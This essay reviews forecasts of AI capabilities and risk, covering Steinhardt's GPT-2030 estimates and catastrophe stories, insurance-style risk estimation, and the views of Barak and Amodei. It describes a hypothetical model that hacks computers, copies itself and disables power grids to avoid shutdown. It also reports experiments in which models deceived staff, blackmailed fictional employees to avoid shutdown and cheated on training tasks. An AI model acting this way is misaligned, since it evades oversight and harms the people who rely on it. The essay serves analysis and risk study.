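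| Chips available | Copies at 5 times human speed | Copies at 125 times human speed | Time for 1.8 million years of work at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that trained the model in 1.2 years | 300,000 | 2,400 | 1.2 years |
| Six times as many | 1.8 million | 14,400 | 2.4 months |

The company could finish in 2.4 months if it had trained the model in 2.4 months or had six times as many chips. Steinhardt thinks an owner with a strong enough reason could perhaps run ten times as many copies by using more hardware, so the claim is possible, but it needs the extra assumption that the company adds hardware.

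The column for 125 times human speed uses his k² rule, so the real numbers would probably be lower. One version of the post gave 360,000 copies at this speed, a fifth of 1.8 million. Tom Davidson, the researcher who extended Cotra's model, noticed that this would raise total output without adding computing power, and Steinhardt corrected it. If total output falls to a fifth while each copy runs 25 times faster, the number of copies has to fall to 1/125.

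*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* accepts the figure of 2.4 months and calculates that about 40 million people, almost the entire labour force of Germany, would have to work full time to keep up with GPT-2030. If it ran only on the chips from a 1.2-year training run, GPT-2030 would match about 6.6 million people. That is still an enormous workforce for one company, but it would pose a different planning problem for a government than 40 million workers would.

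### Thousands of years of experience a day

Steinhardt expects GPT-2030 to learn quickly from its users, because a central computer can average the adjustments from all the copies and send the result back to each of them. If a million copies learn at human speed, they gain a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounds down to 2,500.

Steinhardt has two reasons for thinking a million copies is realistic. One is that the training hardware could run 1.5 million. The other is demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he estimates that they received about 50,000 days' worth of text each day. With 20 times as many users, the total would reach a million days.

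A commenter on his post doubted that this experience would be worth as much as human learning. People who study a subject look for gaps in their knowledge and follow a question for years. A model that learns from its users gets only the questions they bring, and they are more likely to bring ones they expect it to answer well, so its weaknesses could persist. A commenter on the follow-up post added that GPT-2030 would probably need far more data and computation than a person to learn the same thing. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4.

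Both objections concern how much a model learns from each conversation, but Steinhardt calculated only how many conversations it could have. His figure is most relevant to skills that come from seeing many cases. A model that had seen a million people react to bad news could learn a lot about such reactions, even if it learned little from each person.

### Which work it would change

Steinhardt names three limits on this workforce. Its skills would be uneven because it learned from very different material than people do, so it might prove hard theorems but fail at tasks a child can manage. It would have to wait and pay for experiments, as people do. And it would get stuck if left alone for too long, as models in 2023 did after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. He guessed that GPT-2030 would last for several human-equivalent days. If it ran at five times human speed, someone would have to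 check on it every several hours.

He turns these limits into a test. GPT-2030 would have the greatest effect on work that meets all of these conditions:

- It relies on skills in which the model is strong compared with people.
- It needs no outside data, or only data that someone can collect quickly and easily.
- It splits into steps the model can do reliably, or a computer can check the results and steer the model.

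Mathematics best suits GPT-2030 because proofs need no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Steinhardt expected the system to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. He counts only about 3,000 mathematicians in the United States and concludes that GPT-2030 could produce ten times their annual output every few days. That output would take 30,000 working years, or about 6,800 years of round-the-clock work. Even with the smaller hardware, 300,000 copies running at five times human speed would finish it in less than two days.

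However, mathematicians also decide which theorems are worth proving, and no computer can check that decision. GPT-2030 could produce an enormous number of correct proofs of theorems that mathematicians don't consider important, so Steinhardt's summary that it could automate "almost all mathematics research" goes further than his test supports.

Social science meets the conditions only in part, so the test is more useful for sorting projects than whole disciplines. Steinhardt points out that many papers consist mostly of finding sources, sorting and labelling them, and looking for patterns. Suppose an economist wants to know whether judges became harsher during recessions and has 200,000 old court rulings to classify. GPT-2030 could split the job into small pieces and finish it in an afternoon. Suppose another economist wants to test the effects of paying every household in a hundred villages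 a basic income for ten years. GPT-2030 could help to design that study and analyse the results, but the study would still take ten years.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Steinhardt cited a median Metaculus forecast of 2028 for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Steinhardt had wanted to correct people's tendency to underestimate AI progress, and the forecasters he relied on underestimated it here too.

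In 2023, a researcher who posts as xuan accepted Steinhardt's forecasts about speed and copying but not the one about superhuman skills. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, often learn shortcuts instead of general methods for solving multi-step problems, and xuan did not see how more data or computing power would fix that. Someone replied that seven years was a decent amount of time to find a better type of network. xuan agreed, but thought Steinhardt should then have said his forecast depended on new algorithms as well as scale. The Olympiad results suggest that xuan's doubt about skills was too strong. The point about algorithms has held up better, because developers did change their methods, most visibly by getting models to reason at length before answering.

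Research mathematics is harder to judge. Steinhardt gave even odds that, on five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, GPT-2030 would prove more than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and prove them faster. AI systems have since proved new theorems, which fits his expectations. But developers choose which successes to publish, and these don't show how often a model would fail on a theorem picked at random or how the professors would have done. Steinhardt's test would be fairly cheap to run and would give better evidence than more published successes.

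In programming, Steinhardt cited a Metaculus forecast that a model would solve 80% of the hard problems in a set called APPS by 2027. The best system he mentioned had solved about a quarter. He thought 80% would beat all but the very best humans. Most comparisons in 2026 are between AI systems, and they use different tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents, at about 60% of the cost. This doesn't show how either would compare with a good programmer. The fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported shows that such models are very useful to programmers, but not that they outperform all but the best of them.

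His guess about autonomy may also have been too cautious, depending on what he meant by a day. In 2026, METR found that AI could complete tasks that take skilled humans at least 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is two working days, close to "several", but only two-thirds of a day if a human-equivalent day has 24 hours, as in his other calculations. Steinhardt also had in mind how long a user could safely leave the model unsupervised, and few managers would leave an employee unsupervised for two days if half of the resulting work was unusable.

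### What Kokotajlo found missing

Daniel Kokotajlo praised the post but found two large gaps in it. One was the effect of AI on AI research. Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to write code, run experiments and report the results, which might give a graduate student the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. Kokotajlo argued that, if so, a model from 2027 would already speed up research substantially, and the abilities that Steinhardt predicted for 2030 would arrive sooner.

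This is a problem for any first-order forecast. Someone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever drove past change will continue at about the same pace, but here the AI being forecast would change that pace. How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that the loop was still too weak in 2026 to keep accelerating by itself, but even a weak loop would bring some dates forward.

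The early Olympiad gold is poor evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, though. In early 2025 it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, so AI is unlikely to have contributed much to that result. Better training methods or overly cautious forecasts are more plausible explanations.

Kokotajlo also questioned the limit on autonomy. He predicted that once a model could work reliably for one day on many kinds of tasks, it would quickly learn to work for weeks, months and years, because longer tasks require largely the same skills. Another commenter thought that models would still need regular check-ins, just as an employee who works alone for several days may be able to continue but no longer know exactly what the manager wants. If that is right, even better models would need check-ins, and Steinhardt's limit would last longer than Kokotajlo expected.

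The other gap was misalignment. Kokotajlo expected GPT-2030 to understand its own situation and to pursue goals, at least when connected to software that lets it act, and asked why it would not then be a powerful adversary of humanity. Steinhardt might think that it would simply follow harmless instructions, that training would make it safe, or that it would lack some ability it needed to do lasting damage. Steinhardt does not say which in the post. The trends could not have settled the question, because training compute and words per minute help to estimate how much work a system can do, but not whose aims the work would serve. Five months later, Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023) addressed the question with four stories in which a system like GPT-2030 contributes to a catastrophe.

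## Catastrophe stories about GPT-2030 and how to put numbers on them

Steinhardt's *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (2023) considers two ways that GPT-2030's capabilities could lead to harm. People might deliberately use the system to cause harm (misuse), or the system might pursue aims that nobody intended (misalignment). Ten days later he published four stories that combine the two in different ways. Each ends in a catastrophe, by which he means human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the permanent loss of infrastructure that society depends on.

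### Unwanted drives

Steinhardt defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. A drive is unwanted if developers did not build it in and it has bad consequences. For example, a chatbot has an unwanted drive if it keeps insisting on a fact it invented and tries to convince a doubtful user, whereas inventing the fact is only an error. He prefers "drive" to "goal" because something can do great damage without aiming at anything, like a bull in a china shop, so his argument doesn't require GPT-2030 to have goals.

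One source of unwanted drives is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to maximize traffic speed on a highway. It blocked the on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway moved quickly while traffic as a whole got worse.

Skills that were useful in training can also persist as drives, much as well-fed cats still hunt birds. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney tried to convince a user that the year was still 2022. Steinhardt speculates that a useful habit of correcting misinformation had combined with examples of manipulation in Sydney's training text.

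Most drives should be fairly harmless because they limit themselves, as thirst fades after a drink. Steinhardt expects training on varied tasks to produce such limits, since a model that always did one thing would score badly on everything else. But a drive to persuade people might be useful so often that training never limits it. Later training on a narrow task might also remove a limit the model had already learned. An unlimited drive is dangerous in a very capable system because money, computing power and influence help with almost any aim, even collecting facts about physics.

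Misuse makes such drives more likely. Someone who trains a model to attack computers is rewarding aggressive behaviour, and is probably less careful than an ordinary developer. Steinhardt thinks developers can probably solve misalignment if they work hard at it, so he expects some of the largest risks to come from people who don't try.

### The four stories

The stories require a stronger system than the one Steinhardt derived from trends. He adds human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world, and calls the result GPT2030++. His median date for it was 2035. He offers no trend to support this addition, so a reader could accept every trend in his first post and still doubt it.

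In the first story, a user asks the model to collect everything it can find about physics. The model stops after a few facts, but the user has it continue in a loop for weeks. A language model tends to continue the pattern of its own earlier output, so its drive to acquire information gradually overrides its safety training. It breaks into other computers to run thousands of copies of itself. When it infers that people will try to shut it down, it disables power grids and communications first.

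This story relies on running many copies of the model, since about 2,600 copies can do 50 years of thinking in a week. Steinhardt keeps the number in the thousands because operators guard the largest data centres closely. Even so, the engineers he consulted thought that running the model across ordinary home computers would be about 1,000 times less efficient, which would make even the largest such network he estimated about ten times too small for that many copies. They found smaller data centres a more plausible target.

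The loop is the weakest step. One commenter objected that if one user could cause this, thousands of a popular model's users would cause it at the same time. The developer would then probably notice milder cases first. Another commenter doubted that continuing a pattern could explain the behaviour, since a model that repeats itself should keep looking up facts, not invent a new way of getting them. A limit on how long the model can run unattended would stop the loop early. A second model could also stop it by checking each action without reading the long history that led to it.

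The second story begins with ordinary business competition and takes months or years. Companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems make them money. The systems learn to obey the law, but owners also reward them for weakening competitors and finding ways around regulations. Eventually one company makes its system so ruthless that the system sets out to eliminate every rival. The system develops household robots that contain hidden weapons and are so cheap that people buy hundreds of millions of them.

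The system needs its superhuman persuasion to keep its owners and the public on its side, and the added planning ability to carry out a scheme that lasts years. It is hard to believe that nobody would find the weapon. Steinhardt answers that hidden flaws are difficult to detect, and mentions one in Yahoo's servers that the public learned about only many years later. But this world also has many rival companies with their own AI systems, and each would have good reason to take a competitor's robot apart. Regulators could prevent this catastrophe by requiring such an inspection before sale, with inspectors who use another company's AI.

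In the third story, a government uses AI to attack one organisation, as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The model spreads by copying itself and makes smaller versions that can run on weaker computers. Some versions lose the restriction to the chosen target, so they spread further than the others and eventually infect a large share of the world's computers and phones. Because they keep finding new weaknesses, every attempt to rebuild fails and people lose their digital devices for good.

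This story depends on hacking skill and self-copying. The least restricted versions multiply fastest, as with a natural virus, so no version has to hate anyone or plan a takeover. It is doubtful that the damage would be permanent, because a version small enough to run on a phone would have to keep outwitting defenders who can run full-sized models in data centres. A security researcher Steinhardt consulted thought that computer security had generally improved since the Slammer worm, which spread very quickly in 2003. It may now be impossible to infect a large fraction of all computers, though a strong enough attack might still do it. Defenders could prevent this outcome by using the larger models to fix weaknesses first, and by keeping some essential networks disconnected so that they had something to rebuild from.

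The fourth story is about misuse alone. Terrorists steal a future AI model with a deep understanding of biology and recruit a few biologists. After two years they have a virus deadlier than natural ones and threaten to release it. The story relies on superhuman skill in protein design, but this is skill at forming hypotheses, and the group would still have to do the laboratory work. Steinhardt points out that laboratories that can design new organisms took many years to build up their equipment and practical know-how.

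The two biology experts he consulted leaned towards thinking that this exact plan was infeasible, partly because the group could not test its virus on people. They also thought, with much uncertainty, that other routes could more plausibly lead to a virus that kills 1% to 10% of the world's population. Better security against theft of the model would prevent this scenario. If the group instead used a model that anyone can download, companies that make DNA could still screen their orders.

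Steinhardt finds the second and third stories the most plausible and the biological one the least. He gives each story a probability of between 3% and 20%, but this is only the probability that something like it is possible. For the catastrophe to happen, a system as capable as GPT2030++ would also have to attempt it and succeed. When he looked into the details, he found the hacking and biological stories more difficult than he had expected, which moderately lowered his estimate of catastrophic outcomes from AI.

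### Why detail convinces people

Steinhardt looked for obstacles that would make the catastrophes less likely and asked specialists to find more. Details that merely fill out a story usually raise people's estimates of its probability.

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because a suspension occurs in every case where both events happen.

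Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start with an easier question: how likely would the suspension be if the invasion had already happened? That probability may be fairly high, and people do not lower it enough to account for the small chance of an invasion.

The same thing can happen with stories about GPT-2030. Suppose the biological story has five steps: the terrorists steal the model, recruit biologists, make the virus, avoid detection and release it. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance of the first two alone is 25%. But a reader who is told how the group recruited its biologists and where it hid may find the whole story easier to believe than a statement that terrorists will steal the model and recruit biologists.

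Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also give an answer that is too low. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of Nate Silver, an election forecaster who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 1.6% for all six. By the same method, Trump should have had a 25% chance after passing the first four stages, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A single surprise doesn't prove that 1.6% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than many people thought, so his chances at the fifth should be higher than they seemed at the start.

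Likewise, terrorists who can steal a well-guarded model without anyone noticing are probably good at hiding a laboratory. If the chances of the five steps are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the combined chance is about 15% instead of 3%. Some steps may also be unnecessary. For example, the first story includes hacked surveillance cameras, but the model could do a lot of damage without them. Steinhardt avoids part of this problem by estimating the probability of "something like" each story rather than the exact sequence of events.

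### Adding up unlikely stories

Even if each of twenty stories has only a 3% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does may be large. It depends on how the stories are related.

| How the twenty stories are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 60% |
| They are independent | 46% |
| All need the same security failure, which has a 10% chance, and each then has a 30% chance | just under 10% |
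| They are one story told in twenty ways | 3% |

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, another forum post, warns about this kind of sum. Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can keep listing routes to it and slightly overestimate the probability of each. If the twenty independent stories each had a 1% chance instead of 3%, the combined chance would be 18% instead of 46%.

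Steinhardt's percentages for his four stories can't simply be added, because the stories overlap. The first and third both require an AI to break into many computers despite its opponents' best efforts, so both become much less likely if defenders turn out to have the advantage. The percentages also describe what is possible rather than what will happen, which is another reason not to add them.

### Storytellers and underwriters

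Steinhardt wrote the stories and then judged them himself, with some advice from experts. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving these jobs to different people. Its model is a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Although the bombing never happened, the insurers could work out a figure from the buildings and workers they covered.

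Carpenter and colleagues want to do this regularly for AI, and to ask for frequencies as well as losses. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of the government, writes a detailed account of one imagined catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would occur and what it would cost.
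3. The agency combines these estimates with figures for catastrophes that have really happened, and publishes the result.
4. It writes a new account and repeats the process.

Their formal model sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves a catastrophe from the last group to the second. The model assumes that events of each kind arrive at random at some average rate, regardless of how long ago the last one was, and that each causes a loss whose size also varies at random. The average yearly loss from each kind of event is then:

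expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

An invented example for one country shows how this works.

| Event | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run attack closes a hospital network (has happened) | once in 2 years | $200 million | $100 million |
| AI-run attack cuts a region's power for a week (imagined) | once in 50 years | $20 billion | $400 million |
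| Terrorists use AI to cause an epidemic (imagined) | once in 1,000 years | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

The total is $2.5 billion a year. An analyst who looks only at past events would put it at $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues also consider analysts who have no formal procedure but still notice some of the imagined risk. Analysts who notice a fifth of it would put the total at $580 million.

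No year would have the average loss. In most years the country would lose at most a few hundred million dollars, but in one year in a thousand it would lose $2 trillion. The model therefore tracks how widely losses vary as well as their average. If each event causes a fixed loss, the standard deviation in this example is about $63 billion, almost all of it from the epidemic.

The agency has to define the events so that they don't overlap. If the power cut also closes hospitals, the agency should count that loss in only one row. Events that merely tend to happen together are less of a problem, because their average losses can still be added, but they make a very bad year more likely.

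### What the estimates can support

The main reason to separate the storytellers from the underwriters is that the underwriters can then view a frightening story sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. This should help, but the analysts in Istanbul were also professionals judging scenarios that other people had written, and they still gave the more detailed one a higher probability. Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in causes and context. This detail helps underwriters estimate the damage, but it probably also makes them overestimate the frequency. The agency could check for this by asking a second group of underwriters to estimate the frequency of the outcome without seeing the story.

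Nobody can check the estimates for events that have never happened. If the underwriters expect the epidemic once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, the total falls from $2.5 billion to $700 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but in their basic model these errors average out to zero. They would not if the same story had frightened all the underwriters.

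Their mathematical results are also weaker than they might appear. They measure the error of an analyst who doesn't speculate against the speculators' own estimate, not against the true risk. This shows that leaving out imagined catastrophes gives a lower total, but not that the higher total is closer to the truth. They also find that when storytellers exaggerate, underwriters can correct for it if their errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger. That seems optimistic, since the biggest disasters have the least evidence.

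Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new weakness. Storytellers may keep inventing variations on what they already know. Terrorists could learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI might choose a kind of harm that nobody had written about, so some stories would have to stay secret.

The method also works poorly for the worst of Steinhardt's outcomes. It requires a finite average loss, and underwriters have no price for human extinction. A scenario with an infinite loss would outweigh everything else in the table, however unlikely it was. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to impose the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined a world-ending outcome.

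Rough estimates can be good enough for choosing safeguards. Suppose screening DNA orders costs the country $50 million a year and halves the risk of the epidemic. The screening is worth its cost if the epidemic would otherwise happen more than once in 20,000 years. Underwriters who disagree about whether the epidemic is a one-in-1,000-year or a one-in-10,000-year event can therefore agree to pay for the screening.

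### Barak's case for narrow rules

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more worried about what governments might do in response to such stories. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he imagines, without predicting the year, that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks what could have caused it. His list includes misuse and misalignment, but also a few people taking control of a democracy and authoritarian countries gaining power over democratic ones.

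Barak argues that protecting against one of these outcomes can make another more likely. If a government allows only a few trusted organisations to use the strongest AI, terrorists will find it harder to get help with a weapon, but those organisations will gain a large advantage over everyone else. A government could also use AI against its opponents. Barak adapts Amodei's phrase to describe a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign. He therefore wants restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical risks.

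In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes fixing software cheap and gives even a small hospital round-the-clock security staff. He would put at least as much effort into giving defenders good AI as into keeping it from attackers. If he is right, Steinhardt's third story becomes much less plausible. Barak is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks models should refuse dangerous requests, but because freely available models keep improving, he expects refusals only to give time for better vaccines, earlier outbreak detection and DNA order screening.

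He is also less worried than Steinhardt about models escaping control. According to Barak, current models show "bounded misalignment". They may misunderstand a task or pursue it by unacceptable means, but they don't pretend to do it while secretly working on something else. A developer can then use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. He cites an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with a chain of reasoning whose summary is over 45,000 words long. He thinks that if models can already carry out plans that long without scheming, greater ability does not automatically lead to scheming. He concedes that scheming might still emerge, and that a model that schemed well would be hard to catch.

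In Steinhardt's first story, however, the model starts out doing what the user asked, only far too much of it, rather than secretly scheming. This fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment quite well. Barak accepts that such a failure could be extremely harmful where the stakes are high. His answer is monitoring, which would have a good chance of catching the model when it first broke into another computer.

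If things go badly, Barak thinks the most likely explanation is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine, as they did before the First World War. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models, and a secret arms race with China ends in a first strike. This particular sequence is improbable for the same reason as Steinhardt's stories. But a hot mess could happen in many ways, and Tversky and Kahneman found that people who judge by scenarios tend to underestimate the probability of such outcomes. A hot mess would also be very hard to insure against, because it overlaps with every other item on Barak's list.

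The weakness of Barak's rule is that a risk may become measurable only after it has done damage. Shah and colleagues describe this evidence dilemma, which is most serious for irreversible harms. Barak also relies on hypothetical risks himself, since nobody has measured how likely AI is to help a small group seize power. He can reply that this danger at least has a history, because democracies have often collapsed without AI. He is also open to some broad measures. He doubts that a pause in AI development would reduce competition or be easy to verify, but he wants to keep a verified pause as an option, mainly because it could give safety research time to catch up.

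Screening DNA orders is narrow enough for Barak, and in the invented example it is worth paying for even if the epidemic is very rare. A rule that keeps the strongest models from the public is harder to judge. It might reduce the expected loss from an epidemic, but the table would need another row for abuse of power by the people who still had access, and the underwriters would have little evidence for estimating that risk.

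## Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter

Barak adapted the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, who uses it to summarize what he calls "powerful AI". Amodei defined the term in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay about the benefits of AI, and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay about the risks. He heads Anthropic, which is trying to build and sell this kind of AI.

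### The definition

| Property | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing |
| Skill | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in those fields |
| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely has: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and internet |
| Autonomy | Tasks that take hours, days or weeks, with questions to the user where necessary |
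| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Copies | Millions, working separately or together, on the computers that trained the model |
| Shared learning | Left open |
| Physical reach | No body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give people directions |
| Cost | Left open |
| Goals | Left open |
| Owner | Left open |
| Date | Perhaps one to two years after January 2026, perhaps much later |

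Amodei's system is much stronger than Steinhardt's GPT-2030, which would be superb at mathematics but poor with physical objects, and would get stuck after several days. Amodei's definition includes no such weaknesses. He thinks models improve fairly evenly across skills, so uneven abilities may not matter in the end.

Amodei also assumes higher speeds and more copies than Steinhardt does. In Steinhardt's forecast, the chips that trained GPT-2030 could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed, which would do 1.5 million human-equivalent years of work in a year. A million copies of Amodei's powerful AI would do 10 million at the bottom of his speed range and 100 million at the top. Steinhardt expects that running GPT-2030 faster would reduce its total output, while Amodei doesn't say whether the same chips could run millions of copies at the highest speed.

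### The national security adviser

In the January essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. The country has 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and the adviser has to decide what to worry about.

This country goes beyond the definition of powerful AI, because a country governs itself indefinitely, while powerful AI works on a task for weeks and asks for clarification like an employee. Amodei put the country's population at 10 million people in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), and at 100 million in June 2026.

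His figures for speed do not agree either. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", yet the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Amodei may be allowing for time spent waiting on the outside world, but he doesn't say so. If the adviser's government needs 30 days to agree on a response, the country gets 300 days of thinking time at ten times human speed, about eight years at a hundred times and about 25 years at three hundred times. A government might cope with an opponent that has had ten months to prepare, but coping with one that has had 25 years would be much harder.

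### What the country wants

The adviser first asks about the country's intentions. If it were hostile, Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world, since it could divide its geniuses among tasks such as cyberattacks, weapons research and diplomacy. They have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots or pay humans to act for them. The risk therefore depends on whether AI systems would ever choose to do this, and Amodei rejects two confident answers to that question.

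Amodei cites experiments against the view that AI systems cannot turn on people because companies train them to do what people ask. Proponents of this view compare them to a robot vacuum cleaner, which doesn't turn murderous because it has no source for such an impulse. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, it deceived and undermined Anthropic employees. When they told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same.

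In another experiment, the researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left openings for cheating. Claude cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the role of a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them find faults in the tasks. Under this instruction, cheating no longer clashed with the role of a good person.

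Critics call such experiments artificial because the researchers practically push the model into misbehaving. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognise only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. He also doubts that companies would catch every problem before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some tests as tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it took a test for a real situation. These findings are good evidence that training can go wrong in ways developers do not expect, but much weaker evidence that a model would keep up a hostile plan for months.

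The other confident answer is that a takeover is inevitable. The argument is that power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek it. Steinhardt made a similar point about money and influence. Amodei thinks the argument rests on a hidden assumption that models pursue one goal single-mindedly. Anthropic's researchers find instead that a model picks up many humanlike personalities from its training text, and that later training makes some of them more prominent. Amodei also distrusts the argument because he has seen too many neat theories about AI behaviour fail.

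Amodei does accept a weaker version of the argument, which doesn't require models to have a general drive for power. Models develop odd behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours will be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve extinction because they eat animals.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei describes the views of more worried people so badly that some become straw men. Many of those people would say they expect very capable systems to become single-minded and have argued at length for that view. Findings about the personalities of present models don't settle whether they are right. Amodei himself expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks.

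Amodei's remedies for autonomy risks start with AI companies. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" that sets out values and the reasons for them, hoping that a consistent character will hold up better in new situations than a list of rules. Researchers also study what a model computes internally, which could reveal problems that don't show in its behaviour. Amodei says companies should also monitor models in use and publish what goes wrong. He asked governments only for transparency laws at this stage, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He did not want to impose heavy burdens on people who doubt the risk, because they may be right.

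### If the country obeys

If the geniuses are instead mercenaries who follow instructions, the adviser has to ask who might hire them. Amodei worries most about biological weapons. He argues that, until now, the people able to make one have seldom wanted to, since a trained virologist usually has a career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. AI could coach him through the work over several weeks, much as tech support helps someone fix a computer.

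An invented example shows why this worries him. Suppose one person in ten million would release a plague if he could. Among 30,000 people with the necessary skill, the expected number who would do so is 0.003. If AI gives the skill to 100 million users, the expected number rises to ten.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would go through with an attack. The work takes months of patience, the attacker might infect himself, and a disease doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. In the example, this would lower the one in ten million. But the pool of users has grown more than 3,000-fold, so the share willing to persist would have to fall by the same factor to cancel the effect. Laboratory work also remains an obstacle, as it was in Steinhardt's story about terrorists. Anthropic estimated in mid-2025 that models might already double or triple the chance of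 success in several relevant areas, which is a much smaller effect than giving everyone a virologist's skills.

His remedies here are more specific. Anthropic runs a second program that blocks dangerous answers, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He wants laws requiring gene-synthesis companies to screen orders, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He also supports better vaccines, air purification and early detection, but expects less from them because a disease spreads faster than a government can respond.

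The adviser's third question is what happens if a dictator or a company controls the whole country of geniuses. Repression now needs many people to carry out orders, some of whom refuse, but automated drones, surveillance and propaganda would need very few. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed in order by democracies that turn these tools on their own citizens, undemocratic states that host large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own.

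Amodei wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and to use AI for their own defence, except in ways that would make them more like their opponents. He therefore rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and closer scrutiny of AI companies. But the military systems he wants democracies to have could also help a government seize power at home. He acknowledges this tension and tries to manage it by limiting domestic use.

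Even a peaceful country of geniuses could do harm by competing with human workers. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Workers have usually moved to new jobs when machines took over their old ones. He expects this to be harder with AI that can do law, finance and consulting at once and also learn the new jobs. Wealth could become very concentrated. Labour worldwide is worth about $60 trillion a year, so a company that supplied a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price would earn $3 trillion a year. His remedies include faster data on job losses, companies that use AI to do more instead of cutting staff, and eventually much higher taxes on those who gain most.

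The last question covers other possible effects of rapid change, such as risky attempts to enhance human intelligence, addiction to AI companions and a loss of purpose. Amodei proposes little here beyond training models to serve their users' long-term interests and using trustworthy AI to help foresee problems.

### Where copies differ from a country

Unlike a real country, which has land, farms, power stations and an army, the AI copies run in buildings that somebody owns and stop when the electricity does. A sensible adviser would therefore first ask where the datacenter is, because if it is in her own country, she can send the police. Amodei doesn't ask this because in each of his questions he assumes a different owner, or a country beyond anyone's control.

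In the thought experiment, the country also appears all at once. Real models improve in steps, so governments and rivals can study weaker versions first and use them to defend themselves. The scenario therefore exaggerates the surprise, though less so if AI research speeds up sharply.

Fifty million people disagree with one another, and some of their mistakes cancel out, but copies of one model share its blind spots. If the model overlooks a certain kind of error in a bridge design, a million copies will probably approve the same faulty bridge. The country in the datacenter would therefore provide far fewer independent judgements than a human country of the same size.

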